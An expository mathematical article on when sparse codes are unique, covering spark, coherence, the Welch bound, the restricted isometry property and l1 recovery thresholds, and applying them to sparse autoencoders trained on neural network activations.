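# When sparse codes are unique in the typical case: restricted isometry, phase transitions and neural network features

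## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the worst-case limit on uniqueness

Sparse coding writes a signal as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large pool of candidates. Sinusoids suit musical signals with strong harmonics, and wavelets (short, localised waves) suit images with sharp edges. Real signals mix such features, so engineers combine several kinds of vector, and the pool soon holds more vectors than the signal has coordinates. Infinitely many weighted sums then reproduce the signal exactly, but there can be a single answer if the sum must use few enough vectors. For a signal with n coordinates, simple guarantees of uniqueness that cover every possible signal hold only for sums of up to about √n vectors. Guarantees for typical signals, or for typical pools of vectors, allow many more, in some cases nearly n. More recently, researchers have begun to describe a neural network's internal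 activity as a sparse sum, and they need to know whether the sum they have found is the only one.

The problem is y = Ax, where the signal y has d coordinates. The matrix A is called the dictionary, and its n > d columns, called atoms, each have length one. The vector x lists the weights on the atoms. It is a sparse code if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and the positions of the nonzero entries are its support.

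If the atoms span the whole space, the solutions of y = Ax form a flat set of dimension n − d, since adding any vector h with Ah = 0 to one solution gives another. Two different codes for the same signal, each with at most k nonzero entries, differ by such an h, which has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if every nonzero solution of Ah = 0 has more than 2k nonzero entries, no signal has two k-sparse codes.

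Three unit vectors in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other, form a dictionary in which one-atom codes are unique but two-atom codes are not. The vectors sum to zero, and every nonzero solution of Ah = 0 is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so it has three nonzero entries. No signal can therefore have two different one-atom codes. But the sum of the first two atoms is also minus the third, and a general point of the plane can be written as a combination of any two of the atoms.

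### Two worst-case rules

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 for the three vectors above. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives the basic rule that a code with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code of its signal if k is below half the spark. The subtraction argument above proves it. This limit on k can't be raised if the guarantee must cover all signals, because any dependent set of at most 2k atoms can be split into two groups of at most k, each of which gives a k-sparse code of the same signal.

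Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches that maximum with probability one, so every code with up to d/2 nonzero entries is unique. But the spark of a given large matrix is hard to compute. Computing it from the definition requires a search through subsets of atoms, and Bruckstein and colleagues consider the task at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

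Coherence is the cheap substitute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, written μ, and it takes only one pass over the pairs. The matching rule is that a code is the unique sparsest one if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This follows from the matrix of inner products of any p atoms, which has ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is below 1, the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the sum of the sizes of the others. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, the matrix is then positive definite, so the p atoms are linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and by the spark rule any code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for its signal.

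This argument assumes that every pair in the chosen set overlaps as much as the worst pair in the whole dictionary, and that the overlaps add up without any cancellation. Both assumptions are pessimistic, and most of the gap between worst-case and typical-case results comes from dropping one or both of them.

### The square-root limit

A good designer might hope to make μ very small. The Welch bound limits how far that can go:

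μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove it in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The n-by-n table of inner products AᵀA has trace n, because each atom has length one, and it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of those eigenvalues sum to at least n²/d, and this sum equals the sum of the squares of all entries of the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, n(n − 1), gives an average square of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest square is at least the average. Equality requires every pair of atoms to overlap by the same amount and all d eigenvalues to be equal. In *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, Strohmer and Heath use graph theory and coding theory to build dictionaries with the smallest possible coherence.

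Once n is at least 2d, the bound puts μ above 1/√(2d), so the coherence rule cannot certify uniqueness for codes with more than about √(d/2) active atoms. As n grows further, this ceiling falls towards √d/2. This square-root limit applies only when the dictionary has substantially more atoms than dimensions. With a single extra atom, n = d + 1, the Welch value is only 1/d, which does not impose a square-root limit.

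Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the Welch bound limits what coherence can certify but does not limit other methods of proof. For example, a Gaussian dictionary has coherence of order √(log n/d), somewhat worse than the optimum. Coherence therefore certifies uniqueness only for codes with fewer than √d atoms, while the dictionary's spark certifies it for codes with up to d/2.

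For some dictionaries, though, uniqueness does fail near √d. Bruckstein and colleagues trace the subject back to a dictionary that joins single spikes with sinusoids. When d = 1,024, a train of 32 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 32 complex sinusoids, so one signal has two codes with 32 atoms each. The coherence of this dictionary is 1/32, so the rule guarantees uniqueness up to k = 16, half the 32 atoms at which it fails. No theorem that uses coherence alone can do much better, because it would have to hold for this dictionary too.

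### Existence of a unique code and success in finding it

A unique code is of little use if nobody can find it. Checking every support is infeasible at realistic sizes, and finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general. The standard alternative is l1 minimization, which chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce y. This problem is convex, and linear programming solves it.

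Under the coherence condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, Bruckstein and colleagues show that the sparsest code is unique and that both l1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time, return it. Past that threshold, whether the sparsest code is unique and whether an algorithm finds it can have different answers, as an example with five atoms in three dimensions shows.

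Suppose the first two of five atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), which point in similar directions, and the other three are (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3, which are mutually orthogonal. Subtracting the second atom from the first gives the signal (0.2, −0.6, 0). No single atom and no other pair reproduces this signal, so the code with weights 1 and −1 is its unique sparsest code. The absolute values of those weights sum to 2. The three orthogonal atoms reproduce the same signal with weights of about −0.27, −0.33 and 0.47, whose absolute values sum to only 1.07. l1 minimization therefore does not select the sparsest code, even though that code is unique. This happens because the first two atoms are so similar that their difference is short, and expressing it through them takes large weights on vectors that nearly cancel.

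### Why neural networks raise the question

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, its activation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe this vector as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. They trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features are sparse (few are present at once), a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions cannot all be orthogonal, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others.

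In y = Ax, the activation is the signal y, the feature directions are the atoms in the dictionary A, and the strengths of the features are the code x. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use this correspondence and propose recovering features from superposition by sparse coding. For the conditions under which this works, they look to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few linear measurements. An engineer usually knows the dictionary, but an interpretability researcher has to estimate it from activations. Shi and colleagues treat recovering the values of features through known directions and identifying the directions themselves as separate problems. Uniqueness of the code for a given A concerns the first problem.

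The usual tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder computes a code from the activation, x = σ(W(y − b)), where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as Ax + b, where the columns of A are the learned atoms. Training adjusts W, A and b to make the squared reconstruction error small over many activations. In the common TopK version, σ keeps the k largest entries. The encoder applies one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, and does not search for the sparsest code or solve an l1 minimization problem.

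In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) explain why it matters whether codes are unique. People use SAE features to explain, monitor and steer models, and two SAEs that offer different mechanisms for the same activation cannot both be right. The paper also proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms, even though they share the same dictionary.

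Their experiments also supply a convenient set of sizes. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and on image patches in the vision model DINOv2-Base. In both cases

d = 768, n = 4,096 and k = 40.

The solutions of y = Ax then form a flat set of dimension 3,328, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports of size 40. The worst-case rules give these results:

| Test | Value | Largest k with a guarantee |
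| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence, best conceivable dictionary (Welch value) | μ ≈ 0.0325 | 15 |
| Coherence, random dictionary | μ ≈ 0.19 | 3 |
| Spark, random dictionary | 769 | 384 |

The random dictionary's atoms are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the median coherence μ across draws is 0.19. In about one draw in six, μ is 0.2 or more and the guarantee drops to k = 2.

The coherence rule therefore cannot certify uniqueness for 40 active atoms, however the 4,096 atoms are arranged in 768 dimensions. Certifying k = 40 requires μ below 1/79, and by the Welch bound that takes at least 2,474 dimensions. The spark rule allows k = 40 in as few as 80 dimensions, provided the atoms are in general position. Neither rule settles whether the SAEs' codes are unique, because failing the coherence test does not show that a second code exists, and the spark figure applies to random atoms, not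 learned ones. The equation also holds only approximately. On Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues left a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to unit length, so uniqueness is useful there only if it still holds with errors of that size.

### What may be typical

Raising the limit from 15 to 40 and beyond requires a theorem about the typical case, which gives up the guarantee either for every dictionary with a given coherence or for every signal. Four different things can be typical, and each leads to its own theorem.

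The dictionary may be typical, as when its atoms are random. Bandeira and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee for this case. In a uniform guarantee, one draw of the dictionary works for every k-sparse signal. The restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, gives guarantees of this kind. In a non-uniform guarantee, the signal is fixed before the dictionary is drawn, and recovery succeeds with high probability over the draw.

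Alternatively, we can fix the dictionary and the support and let only the coefficients vary. Typical-case uniqueness then means that the code is unique for all values of the nonzero entries outside a set of zero volume. The five atoms above are an example. Their spark is 4, which guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes, yet almost every combination of the first two atoms has no other code with two atoms or fewer.

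A typical support is a random choice of positions in a fixed dictionary. The collision between spikes and sinusoids at d = 1,024 requires 32 evenly spaced spikes, and 32 positions picked at random will almost never be evenly spaced. A guarantee for random supports can hold even if some supports are bad, as long as those are rare.

Finally, the data distribution may determine which cases count. Some features in text constantly occur together and others never do, so the set of active features is not uniformly random. Nelson and colleagues therefore impose a form of restricted isometry only on the atoms in the combined supports of pairs of codes that the data produce, and their conclusion holds only for that distribution. This comes closest to what an SAE user wants to know, but it also depends most on facts that someone has to measure.

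Under any of these readings, proving that a code is unique does not prove that a given algorithm will find it. In the running example with random atoms, every code with up to 384 active atoms is unique with probability one, but l1 minimization starts to fail at a sharp threshold well below 384, called a phase transition. An SAE encoder, which uses only one multiplication and a cut-off, may miss a code that l1 minimization would find.

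## Uniqueness for almost every signal below full dimension

For a random dictionary, the spark rule guarantees a unique code for every k-sparse signal up to k = d/2. Counting dimensions is enough to prove that the limit rises to k = d − 1 if the guarantee may exclude a set of coefficients with zero volume.

Suppose that any d atoms are linearly independent and that k is less than d. Fix a support S of k atoms. The signals with a code on S form the k-dimensional span of those atoms, and independence gives each signal only one code on S. A second code with at most k nonzero entries must therefore use a set T of at most k atoms, at least one of them outside S. Since T is no larger than S, some atom s in S is missing from T. A signal with both codes lies in the spans of both S and T.

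The span of T cannot contain the whole span of S. If it did, s would be a combination of the atoms in T, so s and T together would be a dependent set of at most k + 1 atoms. This is impossible because k + 1 is at most d and any d atoms are independent. The two spans therefore meet in a subspace of dimension k − 1 or less, which has no volume inside the span of S, just as a line has no area in a plane. There are finitely many sets T, so the union of these subspaces also has zero volume. So for almost every choice of coefficients on S, no other code with at most k nonzero entries gives the same signal.

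If two supports of k atoms share m atoms, their spans intersect in a subspace whose dimension is the larger of m and 2k − d. When k ≤ d/2, this intersection is just the span of the shared atoms, so uniqueness has no exceptions. When k > d/2, even the spans of supports with no atoms in common intersect in a subspace of dimension 2k − d, which grows by two with each additional active atom.

### Four atoms in three dimensions

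The smallest example has d = 3, n = 4 and k = 2, with atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1) and a₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Any three of these are linearly independent. The four atoms form six pairs, and each pair spans a plane through the origin.

Two pairs with a common atom have planes that meet along that atom. Signals on that line need only the one atom, so nothing is ambiguous there. But a₁ and a₂ span the plane of signals (a, b, 0), while a₃ and a₄ span the plane of signals whose first two coordinates are equal. These planes meet in the line of signals (t, t, 0), and every nonzero signal on it has two codes. For example,

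(1, 1, 0) = a₁ + a₂ = √3 a₄ − a₃.

All other signals in the first plane have only one code with at most two atoms. There are three ambiguous lines, one for each way to split four atoms into two pairs.

### Dictionaries with a smaller spark

The proof uses only the independence of any k + 1 atoms, so it also works when some larger sets are dependent. Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, prove almost-sure uniqueness for k below spark − 1. Elad (2006), in *Sparse Representations Are Most Likely to Be the Sparsest Possible*, had put the limit one atom higher, at k below the spark. If any d atoms are independent, that range includes k = d, where every set of d atoms gives a code for every signal. At k = spark − 1, Elad's result therefore holds only in the weaker sense that almost no signal has a code with fewer entries, though a signal can have other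 codes with equally many.

Elad also argues that uniqueness remains likely beyond the spark. One reason is that a small dependent set lowers the spark of the whole dictionary but affects few supports. Suppose 20 of the 4,096 atoms in the running example were dependent and the rest in general position. The spark would drop from 769 to 20, but a 40-atom support would lose almost-sure uniqueness only if it contained at least 19 of those 20 atoms. A support picked at random does so with probability below 10⁻³⁶. Joel Tropp later proved a uniqueness theorem for random supports in a fixed dictionary.

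### One dimension more than the number of active atoms

In compressed sensing, each row of A is one measurement of the code x, so d counts the measurements. Baron, Duarte and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Compressive Sensing*, give the limits for a matrix with independent Gaussian entries:

- With d ≥ 2k, every code with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one, with probability one over the matrix.
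- With d ≥ k + 1, the same holds for any single code chosen independently of the matrix.
- With d ≤ k, apart from pathological cases, no code with k nonzero entries is uniquely recoverable.

For d = 768 the limits are 384 active atoms for all signals and 767 for almost all. At 768, uniqueness is gone.

The k + 1 theorem applies to a fixed code and a dictionary drawn afterwards, while the dimension count applies to a fixed dictionary and varying coefficients. Both describe the same zero-volume set of bad code and dictionary pairs. Baron and colleagues prove their version by holding back one measurement as a test. They use the other d − 1 measurements to find a candidate code on each possible support. A wrong candidate x′ passes the test only if the last row of the matrix is exactly orthogonal to x − x′. Because that row is random and independent of the candidates, each wrong candidate passes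 with probability zero. There are only finitely many supports, so the probability that any wrong candidate passes is also zero.

The exceptions between d/2 and d exist. For example, Lai and colleagues split a dependent set of 65 columns from a 64-by-128 matrix into a 50-atom code and a 15-atom code of the same signal.

### Information dimension

The dimension count treats each coefficient as either zero or completely free, but some coefficients are neither. For example, a feature that always has strength one when present has a nonzero coefficient with no freedom. Wu and Verdú's *Rényi information dimension* replaces the count of nonzero entries with a measure of how much freedom the coefficients have.

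The information dimension of a random coefficient X is the limit of H/log m as m grows, where H is the entropy of X rounded down to a multiple of 1/m. This entropy is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe the rounded value. If X is continuous, describing it takes more bits as the rounding gets finer, and the limit is 1. If X takes finitely many values, H stops growing and the limit is 0. If X is zero with probability 1 − γ and continuous otherwise, only a fraction γ of the draws need more bits as the rounding gets finer, so the information dimension is γ.

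In *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2012), Wu and Verdú take n independent coefficients of this last kind and let d and n grow together. If d/n stays above γ, a decoder can recover the code from a linear map to d dimensions with an error probability that tends to zero, but if d/n stays below γ, the error probability tends to one. About γn coefficients are nonzero, so the threshold is d ≈ k, which agrees with the k + 1 theorem. Gaussian matrices reach this threshold, and even a nonlinear encoder cannot go below it if the decoder has to be robust.

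If the nonzero coefficients also take only finitely many known values, the information dimension and the limit on d/n are both zero. A decoder can then rule out any code whose nonzero coefficients include any other value. In the four-atom example, a₁ + a₂ has no competing code if all weights must be 0 or 1.

These theorems hold as n goes to infinity and allow a small probability of error. In *Lossless Analog Compression*, Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues (2018) remove both qualifications. They cut a set into countably many pieces and measure its dimension by how fast the number of balls needed to cover each piece grows as the balls shrink. If the random vector lies with probability one in some set of dimension less than d, then almost every matrix allows recovery with zero error probability. The k-sparse vectors form a union of k-dimensional subspaces, which has dimension k however many subspaces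 there are. So d > k is enough, with no square-root limit and no logarithmic factor.

The theorem also covers curved sets of signals and low-rank matrices. For some curved sets, fewer measurements than the dimension are enough. Alberti and colleagues construct a two-dimensional set whose points can be distinguished by a single linear measurement. They prove that this cannot happen for sets with an analytic parametrisation, which include the subspaces of sparse coding. The recovery theorem proves that a decoder exists but doesn't provide one.

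### Coefficients tied to the dictionary

A set of zero volume can be ignored only if the coefficients don't tend to fall in it. In the four-atom example, the ambiguous signals from a₁ and a₂ are exactly those with equal weights. If these two features always appeared at equal strength, every signal from the pair would be ambiguous.

When the dictionary is random and independent of the coefficients, such a coincidence has probability zero. A neural network learns its feature directions from the same data that determine how strongly the features fire, so this independence can't be assumed. It can fail, for example, when some atoms are sums of other atoms.

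### Finding the code

Neither proof gives a practical method, since both search every possible support. The obvious substitute, l1 minimization, fails here on a set of codes with infinite volume, although almost all of those codes are unique. Lai and colleagues show that once k exceeds d/2, some nonzero solution h of Ah = 0 has at least half of its total absolute value on k positions. For any code on those positions whose signs match those of h, subtracting a small multiple of h leaves the signal unchanged and does not increase the sum of absolute values, so l1 minimization cannot single out the original code.

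Lai and colleagues also tried a heuristic, tail minimization. It solves the l1 problem, picks the k largest entries, minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the remaining entries, and repeats. In random tests with 64-by-128 Gaussian matrices, it recovered codes with more than 32 nonzero entries, past the worst-case limit. They left the analysis of its convergence to later work.

### Noise and near-collisions

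The signal (1, 1.01, 0) has a unique two-atom code in the four-atom dictionary. But a₃ and a₄ can approximate it to within half a percent of its length, so uniqueness doesn't help identify the code when the noise is that large.

When k is below half the spark, every set of 2k atoms is independent. There are finitely many such sets, so some positive constant c satisfies ‖Ah‖ ≥ c‖h‖ for every h with at most 2k nonzero entries. Two k-sparse codes whose signals differ by ε can therefore differ by at most ε/c, although c may be tiny. When k is above half the spark, no positive c exists because some signals have two different k-sparse codes, and there are signals with unique codes arbitrarily close to them.

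The situation is better on average, since a typical signal lies some distance from the collisions. In *The minimax noise sensitivity in compressed sensing*, Reeves and Donoho (2013) study noise sensitivity, the ratio of the squared error in the code to the noise variance, for Gaussian matrices. For the best estimator and the worst sparse code, it is finite if d ≥ k + 3 and infinite if d ≤ k + 1. At k = 767 in the running example, the noise sensitivity is therefore infinite, even though the code is unique with probability one.

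A finite sensitivity can still be very large. Wu and Verdú bound the factor by which their decoder can amplify a disturbance, and the bound grows exponentially in n/(d − k). With unit-length atoms and the running example's d and n, it is about 3 at k = 40, about 180 at k = 384 and about 4 × 10¹³ at k = 700. They think the bound is probably far too pessimistic. A statistical physics calculation, unproven at the time, predicts that for very weak noise the squared error in the code is only k/(d − k) times the squared length of the noise, or about 10 times at k = 700.

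Counting supports shows why the noise has to be so weak. A random signal lies within a small relative distance ε of a given k-dimensional subspace with a probability proportional to ε^(d−k). As k approaches d, this exponent shrinks while the number of subspaces grows. Multiplying the probability by the number of supports gives the error at which one unrelated support should fit the signal by chance. For random atoms with d = 768 and n = 4,096, the estimates are:

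| Active atoms k | Number of supports | Relative error at which one unrelated support should fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.68 |
| 200 | 3 × 10³⁴⁵ | 0.17 |
| 384 | 6 × 10⁵⁵¹ | 0.018 |
| 700 | 5 × 10⁸¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 767 | 10⁸⁵⁶ | about 10⁻⁸⁵⁷ |

At k = 767, nobody could measure a signal precisely enough to make use of the theorem.

In *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018) use this kind of count to bound how many atoms a dictionary needs before every signal has a k-sparse approximation with relative error ε. The number of atoms per dimension, n/d, must be about (1/ε)^(d/k − 1), up to polynomial factors in d/k. The same rate holds if only typical signals need such an approximation. For d = 768, k = 40 and a 10% error, their lower bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ atoms per dimension. At k = 384 the exponent is only 1,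 and the bound no longer rules out a dictionary of ordinary size.

Forty active atoms are therefore far from the range where unrelated supports are a danger. The Pythia-160M SAE's squared error of 0.166 corresponds to a relative error of about 0.41. With random atoms, the expected number of unrelated 40-atom supports that fit a signal that well is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Supports that share most of their atoms are harder to rule out. If 40 nearly orthogonal atoms carry equal weights, leaving out six produces a relative error of √(6/40) ≈ 0.39, so at the SAE's level of error, the fit alone cannot determine which atoms belong in those six places.

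## What the restricted isometry property guarantees

If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, all k-sparse codes are unique, but a little noise may still move them a long way. The restricted isometry property limits how far noise can move a code, and a strong enough version guarantees that l1 minimization finds the code.

Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced the property in 2005. The restricted isometry constant δ_k is the smallest δ for which

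(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. A dictionary with a small δ_k nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse code.

δ_k can also be defined using eigenvalues. The inner products of any k atoms form a k-by-k block of the Gram matrix AᵀA. For unit-length codes on these atoms, ‖Ax‖² ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of the block to the largest. So δ_k is the largest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of any such block. If the atoms have unit length, δ_1 = 0. Two unit-length atoms with inner product c give the eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, so δ_2 is the coherence μ.

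Coherence is easy to compute, but δ_k for larger k is not. The running example, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, has about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ blocks of size 80, and Bandeira and colleagues note that checking the property is NP-hard in general. Checking a single block gives a lower bound on δ_k, so a random sample of blocks can rule the property out but cannot confirm it.

### Unique codes

If δ_2k is below 1, any two k-sparse codes x and x′ that give the same signal are equal. Their difference h = x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Ah = 0. Then (1 − δ_2k)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Ah‖² = 0, so h = 0.

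The same inequality covers noise. If the two signals differ by ε, the codes differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ_2k).

For uniqueness alone, this condition is another form of the spark rule. Davies and Gribonval point out in *The Restricted Isometry Property and ℓp sparse recovery failure* that every k-sparse code is unique if and only if δ_2k is below 1 after multiplying all atoms by a suitable common factor. This rescaling is necessary because eigenvalues far above 1 also increase δ_2k but do not affect uniqueness.

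### When l1 minimization finds the code

ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code if and only if A has the null space property of order k. This property means that, for every nonzero h with Ah = 0, the absolute values of any k entries of h sum to less than half the total for all entries. Zhang (2008) gives a short proof in *On Theory of Compressive Sensing via ℓ1-Minimization*.

Let x be a code that is zero outside a set S of k positions. Any other code for the same signal has the form x + h, where h is nonzero and Ah = 0. On S, adding h can lower the sum of absolute values by at most the sum of |h| over S. Outside S, where x is zero, adding h raises the sum by the sum of |h| over those positions. If every such h has a larger sum of |h| outside S than on S, then x has the smallest sum of absolute values of any code for the signal, so l1 minimization returns x.

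The condition is also necessary. If some h has at least half of its total on S, l1 minimization cannot single out every code on S, by the same argument that Lai and colleagues use for k above d/2. The example with five atoms in three dimensions failed for this reason.

Bandeira and colleagues prove that the null space property holds when δ_2k is below 1/3. Their proof uses the fact that if u and v are k-sparse codes with no active atoms in common, the inner product of Au and Av has absolute value at most δ_2k‖u‖‖v‖. For unit-length u and v, this bound holds because ‖A(u + v)‖² and ‖A(u − v)‖² both lie between 2(1 − δ_2k) and 2(1 + δ_2k), and the inner product is a quarter of their difference.

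Now take a nonzero h with Ah = 0. Sort its entries by size and cut them into blocks h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with the k largest entries in h₀, the next k in h₁, and so on. Because Ah = 0, the vector Ah₀ is minus the sum of the other Ahⱼ. Writing δ for δ_2k,

(1 − δ)‖h₀‖² ≤ ‖Ah₀‖² ≤ δ‖h₀‖(‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖ + …).

Each entry in a block is no larger than the average size of the entries in the block before it. So ‖hⱼ‖ is at most 1/√k times the sum of absolute values in the previous block, and the lengths in the bracket add up to at most ‖h‖₁/√k, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of h. The absolute values in h₀ sum to at most √k‖h₀‖. Together these give

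‖h₀‖₁ ≤ (δ/(1 − δ))‖h‖₁.

The factor is below 1/2 when δ is below 1/3, and then no k entries of h can hold half of its total.

### The sharp threshold

Handling h₀ and h₁ together in the proof improves the bound. The sum of absolute values in h₀ is then at most √2δ/(1 − δ) times the sum outside it. This factor is below 1, as the proof requires, when δ_2k is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Candès (2008) reached this threshold in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*. Later proofs raised it slightly by dividing the blocks differently. For example, Foucart raised it to about 0.465 in *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization*.

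Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, reached the best possible value:

δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Cai and Zhang avoid the loss from cutting h into blocks. Suppose the null space property failed for h, and let α be the average size of its k largest entries. The remaining entries would each be at most α in size, and their absolute values would sum to at most kα. Cai and Zhang prove that any such vector is a weighted average of k-sparse vectors that obey the same two limits. Applying the restricted isometry inequality to each of these sparse vectors combined with h₀ gives a set of inequalities that together lead to a contradiction.

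Davies and Gribonval had already shown that no higher threshold is possible. They found dictionaries with δ_2k arbitrarily close to 1/√2 for which l1 minimization fails on some k-sparse code. Their examples have only one more atom than dimensions, so the solutions of Ah = 0 form a single line and are easy to analyse. When δ_2k is between 1/√2 (about 0.707) and 1, all k-sparse codes are still unique, but l1 minimization may fail to find some of them.

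Cai and Zhang also give sharp thresholds for larger sets of atoms. For any t of at least 4/3, it is enough that δ_tk is below √((t − 1)/t). At t = 3 the threshold rises to 0.816, but the condition must then hold for sets of 3k atoms.

### Noise and approximate sparsity

Real signals contain errors, and real codes often have many small entries besides the large ones. Suppose y = Ax + e, where the error e has length at most ε and x need not be exactly sparse. Let x̂ be the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce y to within ε. If δ_2k is below 1/√2, Cai and Zhang's theorem gives

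‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ D₁ε + D₂σ_k(x)/√k.

The first term is the effect of noise and is proportional to ε. In the second term, σ_k(x) is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of x except the k largest. If x is k-sparse, this sum is zero, so recovery is exact when there is no noise. If a code has 40 large entries and 400 entries of size 0.001, σ_40 is 0.4, and dividing by √40 gives 0.063.

The factors D₁ and D₂ depend only on δ_2k, and Cahill, Chen and Wang (2015) write them out in *The gap between the null space property and the restricted isometry property*. Their formulas give these values:

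| δ_2k | D₁ (noise) | D₂ (small entries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 367 | 155 |

The factors do not grow with d or n, and they are the same for every code. The known bound that assumes only the null space property is weaker, because its noise term contains a factor of √n and grows as the smallest singular value of A shrinks.

Even the best values in the table are too large to give a useful bound for the SAE on Pythia-160M, whose relative error was about 0.41. With δ_2k = 0, the noise term would be 2.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.15, while the code would have a length of about 1. An all-zero code would have an error of about 1, which is already within the bound.

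### Where the square-root limit comes back

Someone who wants to use these theorems needs an upper bound on δ_k. The simplest one comes from Gershgorin's theorem, as in the proof of the coherence rule:

δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

Requiring this bound to be below 1 for sets of 2k atoms gives the coherence rule again, along with its square-root limit. When there are substantially more atoms than dimensions, Gershgorin's theorem cannot be used to show that δ_k is small for k beyond about √d. Random dictionaries have a small δ_k for k nearly proportional to d, so the limit comes from this method of estimating δ_k rather than from δ_k itself.

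The estimate can be far too high because it ignores the signs of the inner products. Here is the Gram matrix of six atoms in which every pair has an inner product of 0.3 or −0.3:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | a₆ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a₂ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| a₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| a₄ | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
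| a₅ | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| a₆ | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Gershgorin's theorem allows the eigenvalues to be as far as 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from 1, so it cannot show that the six atoms are linearly independent. The true eigenvalues can be found from M, the Gram matrix with the ones on its diagonal replaced by zeros. Any two different rows of M are orthogonal, because the products of their entries cancel in pairs, and each row has squared length 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. So M² is 0.45 times the identity, and the eigenvalues of M are ±√0.45 ≈ ±0.67. The Gram matrix is M plus the identity, so its only eigenvalues are about 0.33 and 1.67. If all the inner products were +0.3, nothing would cancel and one eigenvalue would be 2.5, the largest value Gershgorin's theorem allows.

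If every set of six atoms in a larger dictionary did this well, δ_6 would be at most 0.67. Every three-atom code would then be unique, and l1 minimization would find it. With μ = 0.3, the coherence rule guarantees this only for codes of at most two atoms.

In the running example with random atoms and μ = 0.19, the coherence bound on δ_80 is 79 × 0.19 ≈ 15. For a typical set of 80 atoms, adding up the actual sizes of the inner products in each row, instead of using the largest one for all of them, reduces the bound to about 2.7. The inner products also partly cancel, so the eigenvalues of a typical set lie between about 0.5 and 1.7, a deviation from 1 of at most about 0.7. But δ_80 is the largest deviation over all sets of 80 atoms, and it exceeds 1/√2. The l1 theorem therefore does not cover k = 40 for these unit-length atoms, although every 40-atom code is unique.

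It is also possible to get past √d without using the signs. In *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*, where m is the dimension d, Kümmerle and Mixon (2026) get close to d^(2/3) with a different estimate that also uses only the sizes of the inner products.

### Sufficient but not necessary

l1 minimization can succeed on every k-sparse code even when δ_2k is close to 1. The three unit vectors at 120 degrees are an example. Every solution of Ah = 0 is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), in which one entry holds a third of the total, so l1 minimization recovers every one-atom code. The inner products are all −1/2, which gives δ_2 = 0.5.

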